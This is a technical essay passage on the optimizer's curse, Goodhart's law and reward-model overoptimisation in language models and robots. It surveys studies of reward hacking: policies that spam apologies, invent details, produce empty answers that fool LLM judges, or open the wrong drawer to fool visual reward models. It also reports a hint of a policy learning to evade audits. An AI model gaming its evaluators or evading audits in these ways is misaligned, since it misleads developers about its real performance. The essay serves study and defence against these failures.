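The first step holds because no option is worth more than $k$, and the second because no option scores higher than $w$. The right-hand side averages zero, since which option is really best doesn't depend on the scores. So the left-hand side, the winner's score minus its value, averages more than zero unless the best option always gets the top score.

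If three options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is 0.85 too high on average. With ten options it is 1.54 too high. The curse weakens when the options clearly differ, because noise then changes their order less often. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports an average excess of 0.54 for true values of −1, 0 and 1, and 0.21 for −2, 0 and 2. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a faulty simulation. Positively correlated errors also weaken the curse, since an error that all the options share doesn't affect which one wins.

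### The best of 256

Now let the true values vary as well. Suppose that both the true values and the errors are independent and standard normal. A score is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. The largest of 256 standard normal numbers averages 2.83, which gives the winner an average score of $2.83 \times 1.41 = 4.0$. To find what it is worth, use the rule for normal variables with mean zero:

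$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid \hat v] = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,\hat v$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the values and the errors. Here they are equal, so half of any score is error, and the winner is worth 2.0.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
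| 256 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 4,096 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

Searching still helps, because a plan picked at random is worth 0 on average. But the chosen plan's score is twice the real gain. If the error variance were three times as large, the highest-scoring of 256 plans would score 5.7 and be worth 1.4, so more noise in the evaluator raises the top score while making the chosen plan worse on average.

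Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each score towards its prior expectation, using the formula above. This corrects the expected value of the chosen plan, and it can also change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. A plan that scores 5 with an error variance of 3 is worth 1.25 on average, less than a plan that scores 4 with an error variance of 1. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published a similar analysis a year after Smith and Winkler, notes that both papers used this Bayesian approach. Ben-Haim asks where the required probabilities would come from. This is a serious difficulty for a trained evaluator, because nobody has measured its errors on unfamiliar plans.

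Averaging several evaluators reduces the noise only as far as their errors differ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the error variance of an average of $J$ evaluators, each with variance $\sigma_e^2$ and an average correlation $\rho$ between their errors:

$$\sigma_e^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging the scores of four evaluators with independent errors would raise the true value of the top-scoring candidate out of 256 from 2.0 to 2.5. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the value would be 2.2, and even a thousand such evaluators would raise it only to 2.3. Comparing the scores would not reveal a shared error, because evaluators that make the same mistake agree with one another.

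Afrin and Shihab also bound the error from picking the highest score. Their bounds hold for any true values, provided that large scoring errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance $v$. With $K$ candidates, the winner's score is too high by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, apart from any offset common to all the scores. The winner's true value is below the best candidate's by at most twice that on average. For $K=256$ and $v=1$, the first bound is 3.3, compared with 2.0 in the worked example.

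### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the true values are still normal, but the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/(2x^2)$ for large $x$. Errors above 10 then occur once in 200 plans, compared with about once in $10^{23}$ for standard normal errors.

Among 256 plans, the largest error is now typically around 11, while hardly any plan is worth more than 3. The winner is almost always the plan with the largest error, and we can infer very little about its value from its score. A plan with a score of 11 is worth about 0.3 on average. With 25,600 candidates, the winner scores around 110 and is worth about 0.03, hardly more than a plan picked at random.

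Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of options above a score threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent, their tails fall off fast enough, as in a normal distribution, and the true values have no upper bound, this average instead grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for power-law errors like the ones above. With such errors, higher scores go with lower true values among the top-scoring options.

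Limiting the KL divergence doesn't prevent this. If a policy behaves normally 99% of the time and otherwise produces outputs that the evaluator overrates by more than 1,000, its average score rises by at least 10 while its true value hardly changes. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.09, less than that of picking the better of two samples. If the policy instead produces outputs overrated by more than 100,000 once in 10,000 attempts, its average score still rises by at least 10, and the divergence is about 0.001.

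Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such tails by having the chat version of Llama write 16,000 short texts and scoring them with an open reward model, Starling 7B. The scores roughly followed a normal curve. A direct search for high-scoring strings of text found one that scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3. The chat model was so unlikely to write this string that a model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the chat model, and would raise the average score by about 0.02. This is good evidence against the catastrophic case for that reward model, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Other rewards, such as a trading agent's profits, may well behave differently, because financial returns are heavy-tailed.

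If the errors in plans' scores are independent of the plans' true values, the highest-scoring plan is, on average, at least as good as one picked at random. This holds however heavy the errors' tails are, because raising a plan's true value can only improve its chance of scoring highest. So when optimisation makes an agent worse than it was at the start, the errors must depend on what the agent does.

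Requiring the errors to average zero at every level of true value isn't enough to rule out trouble. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true values are standard normal. The evaluator scores options worth between −1 and 1 with normal errors of variance 4, and scores all the others perfectly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, so hard search settles on options worth no more than 1 even though better ones exist. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is actually 1, but the objection stands.)

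### Errors that grow away from the training data

Suppose that people prefer longer answers up to a point. Let $x$ be an answer's length in standard deviations above the average, and let its true value be

$$v = x - \frac{x^2}{4}$$

which rises until $x = 2$ and then falls. A reward model trained on typical answers learns that longer is better and gives each answer the score $x$. For two answers of lengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the difference in true value is

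$$v_1 - v_2 = (x_1 - x_2)\left(1 - \frac{x_1 + x_2}{4}\right)$$

so the reward model ranks them wrongly only if $x_1 + x_2 > 4$. If lengths are normally distributed, that happens in about 0.2% of random pairs. The reward model's held-out accuracy is 99.8%.

Best-of-N sampling with this reward model selects the longest of N answers. The longest of 16 lies about 1.8 standard deviations above the average length and is worth about 1.0. The longest of 256 is worth about 0.8, and the longest of 4,096 about 0.3. The longest of a million lies nearly five standard deviations above the average and is worth about −1, less than an answer of average length. The reward model makes very few mistakes, but they are all on the very long answers that best-of-N selects when N is large.

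Economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), two of which apply to the examples here. In the regressional effect, selecting on an imperfect score also selects for noise, as in the best of 256. In the extremal effect, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between score and value no longer holds, as with the very long answers.

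*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It calls the regressional effect easier to beat, because Bayes' rule handles it. The extremal effect is harder to anticipate. In the length example, someone who estimated the errors from typical answers would find almost none and see no reason to shrink the scores.

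Held-out accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how reliable an evaluator will be under optimisation. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual rewards for robots, cites a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret (the true value lost by not choosing the best behaviour) after optimisation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this happens because optimisation shifts the policy towards outputs that were rare or absent in the data used to train and test the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also traces the failure to outputs that are scarce in the evaluator's training data.

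Picking the highest score can make answers worse even when there are only two to choose from. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as $\alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is the chance that an answer is acceptable and $s$ is a feature that people happened to reward, such as a confident tone. With $\alpha = 0.7$, an answer that is always acceptable but lacks the feature scores 0.70, while one that is acceptable 60% of the time and has the feature scores 0.72. A policy that initially gives each answer half the time is acceptable 80% of the time. Strong optimisation shifts it to the higher-scoring answer, which lowers that rate to 60%.

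### The gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this decline in language models. (This is Leo Gao of OpenAI, not the Gao whose critic for robots appeared earlier.) Tracking true value throughout an optimisation would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of the labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

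They measured optimisation by KL divergence. For best-of-N it follows from a short calculation. Give each possible response its rank $u$ by proxy score, scaled so that the starting policy's ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of $N$ ranks has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N = 256$ the formula gives 4.5. This is lower than the 5.5 for putting all the weight on one of 256 given plans, because the comparison here is with everything the generator might have produced. The formula assumes that responses never tie. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Beirami and colleagues that the formula is an upper bound in general. For example, if a generator always gives the same answer, the divergence is zero for any $N$.

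Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the starting policy's gold score to zero, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fit the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

RL stands for reinforcement learning, and each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under RL, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance. The longest-answer example follows the best-of-N curve, with $\alpha$ near $\sqrt2$ and $\beta$ near $1/2$, because the longest of $N$ answers is roughly $\sqrt 2\,d$ standard deviations above the average.

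Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it still fit with up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite. They attribute most of $\beta$ to the extremal effect, and they attribute the gap between $\alpha$ and the steeper rise of the proxy score to the regressional effect.

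The averages hide a lot of variation between questions. When the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored far higher than the sponge answer and the gold model scored far lower. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model scored it slightly above the sponge answer.

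The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly for both methods, roughly with the logarithm of size, so larger reward models could withstand more optimisation. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ barely depended on size. More data also raised the gold score and reduced the decline, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

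Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. They also found that a KL penalty during reinforcement learning worked like stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

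Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N did for the same change in gold score. KL divergence is therefore of limited use for comparing search with training, because a policy can change a great deal without affecting the proxy or gold score. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

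The gold model is itself a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues expected that more capable models might do so, and that the curves might then no longer hold. This is a good reason not to apply the curves to the agents of 2026.

### How much optimisation the data can support

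Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing rule for data. Suppose the true values of responses are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy learns about them from $M$ comparisons and may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from a starting policy that knows nothing about them. Its average gain in true value, $\Delta$, then satisfies

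$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that any given response is relevant to the prompt.

The limit from $K$ follows from a general inequality, $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The bound is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Because this limit grows with $\sqrt{K}$, the square root of KL divergence is the natural horizontal axis. For a perfect evaluator choosing the best of 256, $K = 4.5$, so $\Delta$ can be at most 3.0 standard deviations, and the evaluator achieves 2.8.

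$M$ limits the policy because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those compared. If every response were relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise this limit by only about 38%. The divergence worth allowing grows with $\log(pM)$. Optimisation beyond that has no more information to use, although the theorem doesn't imply a decline.

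To test this, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The peak gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Plain $\log M$ fit almost as well there, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. With noiseless labels, the square root fit the larger proxies better. The evidence for very slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula, and all of it comes from simulated judges.

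Fresh comparisons can also come from the optimised policy. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same. Retraining would then reduce the extremal effect but not the regressional one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds and found that the decline shrank, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust method, though it left less room for optimisation.

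Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Direct alignment methods train a policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits their results when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. A quadratic in $d$, which Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-N, fitted about equally well, so these data don't show which formula is right.

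With an imperfect evaluator, the true value under best-of-N can rise and then fall as candidates are added. Wahi describes work by Khalaf and colleagues in which it can also improve throughout, decline from the first extra candidate, or decline and then recover. If the starting policy already produces an exploit occasionally, a small KL divergence from that policy is enough to make the exploit common.

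## How reward models and discriminators are fooled

A trained evaluator learns whatever feature separates good examples from bad ones in its training data. Depending on the evaluator, that might be how far an object in the image has moved or how careful an answer sounds. In ordinary behaviour the feature usually accompanies the goal, so the scores look right. Optimising for a high score then produces the feature without achieving the goal.

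### Reward models for text

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Apologising is a good answer to a complaint, but the policy began apologising persistently, and training collapsed. The paper presents the case in a single figure without numbers, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

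The decline can also be gradual. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a reward model's scores kept rising during training while results on an outside evaluation, MindEval, first improved and then fell. Many of the policy's replies began with the same word. The policy exploited the same patterns when it held whole conversations, even though the reward model's input then included the earlier turns with the repetition.

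Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of a policy's gain is undeserved and where it comes from. They trained small policies from the Qwen and Llama families against reward models built from the same two families, and took the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. Economists use "rent" for income that a firm gets by working on its regulator instead of producing anything. Here the rent of a response is its proxy score minus its gold score, both in standard deviations, and the share of an improvement that consists of rent is

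$$1 - \frac{\Delta\,\text{gold}}{\Delta\,\text{proxy}}$$

After 600 training steps, this share was 41% and 43% for the Qwen policies and 61% and 66% for the Llama policies. In one Qwen run, it was 7% after 50 steps. The gold score levelled off instead of falling, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

To find out which behaviours earned excess reward, the researchers used fixed rules to remove one behaviour at a time from the responses, then scored the remaining text again. When both the policy and the reward model came from Qwen, headings, bullet points and similar formatting accounted for 35% of the excess reward. Under the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4% and lists of outside resources for about 5%. Increasing length was associated with another 14% to 30%, and one group of policies went from 218 to 847 tokens (word fragments) per response. Together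 these features account for at most half of the excess reward.

Part of the rest came from content. Wang and colleagues asked the policies ordinary factual questions, and also asked about 300 studies, laws, novels and companies that do not exist:

| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | before training | 10% | 83% |
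| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | before training | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

Both reward models had the same held-out accuracy, 79.8%, so comparing them on accuracy alone would not have shown that they would produce opposite faults. Neither could check facts. The Qwen model had learned to score confident detail highly, so its policies made details up. The Llama model had learned to reward a show of diligence, and its policies explained how to look up the answer without giving it.

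The proxy score also stayed about the same when a response agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, while the gold score was 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower. This behaviour did not become more common, because neither reward model gave it a higher score. Training makes a bad response more common only if an error in the evaluator makes that response score higher than the alternatives.

When the reward models picked the best of 64 responses, increasing their training data from 5,000 to 80,000 comparisons cut the rent share from 42% to 17%. A reward model from the same family as the policy scored the policy's responses about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but was no easier to exploit. These reward models have only one to two billion parameters, so their particular biases may not carry over to larger ones. However, three public series of models with seven or eight billion parameters used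 more formatting after their developers trained them on preferences.

### Language models as judges

When a correct answer can take many forms, developers often have a language model judge whether each answer agrees with a reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a flaw in this method when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only short phrases of the kind that introduce a solution, which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking correct.

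They then gave ten judges ten empty answers, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and stock opening phrases. On questions from many subjects, Llama-3-70B accepted these answers 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%, though o1 accepted 11% for one opening phrase on a different set of questions. Larger models were not always harder to fool, as the small Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 9%. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's instructions helped substantially, perhaps because a judge given the question begins to solve it and credits the empty answer with its own solution.

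A flaw of this kind does damage only if the policy comes across it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, define a pattern's exposure as the expected number of undeserved rewards in one training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot b$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ the share of them that follow the pattern, and $b$ the rate at which the judge accepts it. They used 256 answers per step. If a pattern makes up 4% of the answers and the judge accepts it half the time, it earns about five undeserved rewards per step. At 0.3% of the answers it earns fewer than one, even if the judge accepts it every time.

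Lyu and colleagues tested seven judges on 14 patterns of answers without content and trained a small policy against each judge. The untrained policy almost never wrote such answers (19 times in 174,760), and without preparation it exploited nothing within 300 steps. So before training it against the judges, they mixed the patterns into its fine-tuning data in different amounts. The policy then took up at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it took up was always the one it had been exposed to most, but it was the one the judge accepted most readily in only six of those runs.

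Again, the policy more often exploited the judge that was more accurate on ordinary answers. On hard problems, it exploited the judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems, and the training method explains why. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes a group of answers to each problem, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. With groups of eight, of which the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted answer gets the weight

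$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts one answer in eight, that answer gets a weight of 2.5, and if it accepts six, each gets 0.5. On a hard problem, an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts is often the only one rewarded, so training strongly reinforces it. This is awkward for developers because a model has the most to learn from hard problems.

Random mistakes are much less dangerous. Suppose a judge accepts right answers at rate $a$ and wrong answers at rate $b$, as before, regardless of what the answers look like. Training responds to the difference between these rates, so the signal is multiplied by $a-b$ but still favors right answers as long as $a$ exceeds $b$.

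The experiments collected from 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) broadly agree. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with rewards randomly reversed on 40% of the questions, against 76% with correct rewards. But in another experiment, where the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word, accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The policy did not exploit this flaw when it worked only half the time. Models also tolerate random errors only up to a point, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions.

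A flawed judge can still be useful. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a policy trained against a language-model judge improved its true score from 0.73 to 0.87, as much as one trained against an exact checker. The policies exploited a verifier when it overrated behaviour they could produce.

Judges that score answers against a rubric, or list of criteria, can be exploited in more ways. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model learned to predict what a computer environment would return after an agent's action. It began to add assurances that the operation had succeeded and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Its scores rose, but its simulation did not improve. This is harmful for a planning agent because the world model it relies on now contains the evaluator's bias.

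Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can choose the worse model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the judges used in training with a panel of three stronger ones. Stronger judges greatly reduced undeserved credit but did not eliminate it. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. Reward hacking is difficult to detect from training records alone, so *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in rubric judges so that researchers know what a detector should find.

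### Discriminators in adversarial imitation

In adversarial imitation the evaluator never learns what success is. It learns to tell the agent from the demonstrator. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the method in 2016, and for the drawer it works as follows:

1. A person opens the drawer many times by remote control, and the system records the states and actions.
2. The robot tries with its current policy, and the system records those attempts too.
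3. The discriminator trains on both sets, with the label 1 for the person's records and 0 for the robot's.
4. The system turns the discriminator's output $D$ into a reward, for instance $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is high when a moment looks like part of a demonstration.
5. Reinforcement learning improves the policy on this reward, and the process returns to step 2.

If $p_E(x)$ is how often the demonstrator produces a state and action $x$, and $p_\pi(x)$ how often the robot does, the best possible discriminator trained on equal amounts of both is

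$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_E(x)}{p_E(x) + p_\pi(x)}$$

The reward in step 4 then equals $\log\left(p_E(x)/p_\pi(x)\right)$. Its average over the robot's behaviour is $-\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_E)$, which reaches its maximum of zero when the robot behaves exactly like the demonstrator.

The formula gives full weight to every difference between the two sets of records, including differences unrelated to drawers. Suppose the person recorded the demonstrations in daylight and the robot practises in the evening. The discriminator can then separate the two sets by brightness alone. All the robot's attempts get nearly the same low score, including those that open the drawer, so the policy learns nothing from them. The problem is worse if the robot can influence the irrelevant feature, because it may get a higher score by tilting a wrist camera towards a lamp than by pulling the handle.

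In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), Konrad Żołna and colleagues described this failure in robots that learn from camera images. Their remedy uses images from the start of each attempt, when neither the person nor the robot has done much of the task. Any difference between the person's early images and the robot's must be irrelevant to the task, so they penalise the discriminator for telling the two sets apart. The penalty would not cover a feature that appears only later in the attempt, such as the shadow of the person's arm.

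Retraining the discriminator in every round removes many exploits, because a trick that the robot uses often becomes evidence that the robot produced the behavior. But the discriminator also becomes less useful for comparing plans as the robot's imitation improves. Once the robot imitates perfectly, $D^*$ is one half for everything it does, so a planner could not use it to choose between plans.

### Success classifiers

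A success classifier, or success discriminator, trained on photographs of open and closed drawers may have learned that a dark gap below the worktop means "open". The robot can then fool it by holding its gripper in front of a closed drawer, which looks like a dark gap. The training photographs contain no such failure because nobody thought to stage one.

In 2018 Justin Fu and colleagues proposed a remedy called VICE, short for variational inverse control with events. The user supplies only examples of success. The algorithm collects the states that the robot visits during training, labels them all as failures, and keeps retraining the classifier. With equal numbers of both, the best classifier has the same form as the discriminator above:

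$$D^*(s) = \frac{p_G(s)}{p_G(s) + p_\pi(s)}$$

where $p_G(s)$ is how often a state occurs among the success examples. Suppose the gripper covers the drawer in 0.1% of the success examples and the robot learns to spend 20% of its time that way. The classifier's output for this posture falls to $0.001/0.201$, or about 0.5%, and the trick stops paying.

By design, VICE labels the robot's real successes as failures. This does limited harm, because the user's examples also include real successes. If the robot reaches them as often as they appear in the examples, the classifier scores them at one half, still far above the covered drawer. But if the robot opens the drawer further than in any example, that counts as a failure, and training will discourage it. Like adversarial imitation, VICE is also vulnerable to irrelevant differences between the user's images and the robot's.

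### Opening the wrong drawer

The visual reward models of 2026 are trained on large collections of robot videos and take instructions in natural language. *CriticHack* tested two of them, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, by fine-tuning a simulated arm's policy to open the middle one of several drawers. Robometer takes eight frames of an attempt and estimates the probability of success at the last frame. The reward models had no access to the simulator's internal state, so that state could serve as an independent record of which drawer had moved.

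Before fine-tuning, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In 14.1% it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts, with these changes in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Middle drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

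A developer who looked only at the success rate would have been satisfied with either reward model. The effect also appeared when the researchers ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each kind of policy. The policies opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

Accuracy checks missed the problem because most failures are easy to recognise. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 for guessing. Robometer's was 0.85 overall, but only 0.54 when the failures were wrong drawers. Wrong drawers made up about 17% of the failures, and the overall figure is a weighted average:

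$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

Robometer's scores reflected the kind of action but depended little on which drawer the instruction named. Even when the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer still scored openings of the middle drawer higher.

Gentle optimisation makes a type of outcome more common whenever its average score exceeds the average over all attempts. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. For large $\beta$, the share of attempts with outcome $c$ changes from $p_0(c)$ to about

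$$p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right]$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the average score of that outcome and $\bar r$ the average of all attempts. At the start successes averaged 0.64, wrong drawers 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Both outcomes therefore grew at the expense of attempts that achieved nothing, although the reward model ranked successes slightly higher. Under stronger optimisation only the very top scores matter. In two runs of a separate experiment that chose among 24 fixed noise patterns for the policy, wrong drawers took over and success fell.

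The researchers used the rule to predict results on a second task, stacking a red cube on a block beside a decoy. The policy chose a cube by its position, so the relevant comparison was between stacking the decoy and stacking the target. They predicted that Robometer would reward the wrong choice in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

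Using the rule as a check before training requires a few hundred attempts by the initial policy and a person or an automated system to label the outcomes. The rule's predictions were correct in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of them in advance. But the check depends on knowing which failure to look for. Someone who hadn't thought of wrong drawers would have counted them among the other failures and noticed nothing odd.

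The repair uses the simulator to put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place after each attempt, then re-renders the pictures for Robometer to score. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now appears to have done nothing. The success rate rose by 14.1 points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own record. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers. Robots that train only in the real world can't use the repair, because nobody can reset part of a real scene after an attempt and film the attempt again.

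### Ensembles

Afrin and Shihab use the average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of $J$ evaluators to calculate how many independent evaluators would do as well:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Nine evaluators with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 2.3. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that measured about two effective votes in a panel of nine leading language-model judges. Such judges learn from similar text and similar preferences, so they tend to overrate the same answers. Afrin and Shihab discuss an earlier study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that reward models differ more usefully if they already differ before preference training, but that all of them still share some failures.

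Wang and colleagues tried a cautious ensemble that rewarded each response with the lower of a Qwen and a Llama reward model's scores. Judges from a third model family preferred the trained policy to the policy before training 61% of the time, compared with 67% when training used a single reward model. Responses grew to 728 tokens, probably because both reward models scored long responses too highly, and taking the lower score doesn't remove an error that they share. A direct penalty on length kept responses short but did no better, at 60%.

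Developers need an outside measure of quality to detect an error that all their evaluators share. But that measure's own errors make them all look wrong in the same direction. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with independent errors solve this problem, and they recommend measures of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

### Audits

An audit replaces a response's proxy score with a better one that takes more resources to obtain. Wang and colleagues audited a random share of responses and fined those whose rent was unusually high. They set a larger fine when audits were less likely, so that the expected fine stayed the same.

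Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones, partly because a rare, very large fine dominates the training step in which it occurs. Judges preferred the trained policy 71% of the time when 20% of responses were audited, and 67% of the time when 2% or none were. When 5% were audited and the score was replaced without any fine, they preferred it 68% of the time.

Targeted audits checked responses that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than the Llama one did. They reached 73%, but covered 8.2% of responses instead of the planned 5%, because the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed. The gain per audit was about the same as with random audits. Responses also clustered slightly just below the audit threshold, which suggests that the policy may have been learning to evade audits. This evidence is weak, since the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

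*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also reports a run in which a language model's correctness fell while its verifier's reward rose, and a correction based on audits reversed the fall. Both results depend on having an auditor that is more accurate than the evaluator it checks. Wang and colleagues used a larger reward model, but auditing a frontier system may require a human expert.

### Retraining the evaluator

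Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge on the kind of answer that had fooled others. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted almost none of the answers without content, and it tied for the highest agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts among the judges they tested. The 32-billion-parameter version still accepted up to about 5% of such answers on one collection of questions. The added fragments were all openings, and Zhao and colleagues left open whether phrases typical of the end of a solution might also fool a judge.

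Huang and colleagues update the reward model while the policy trains and feed it the policy's internal activations. With Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-adjusted win rate in a chat comparison from 28.4% to 34.5%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

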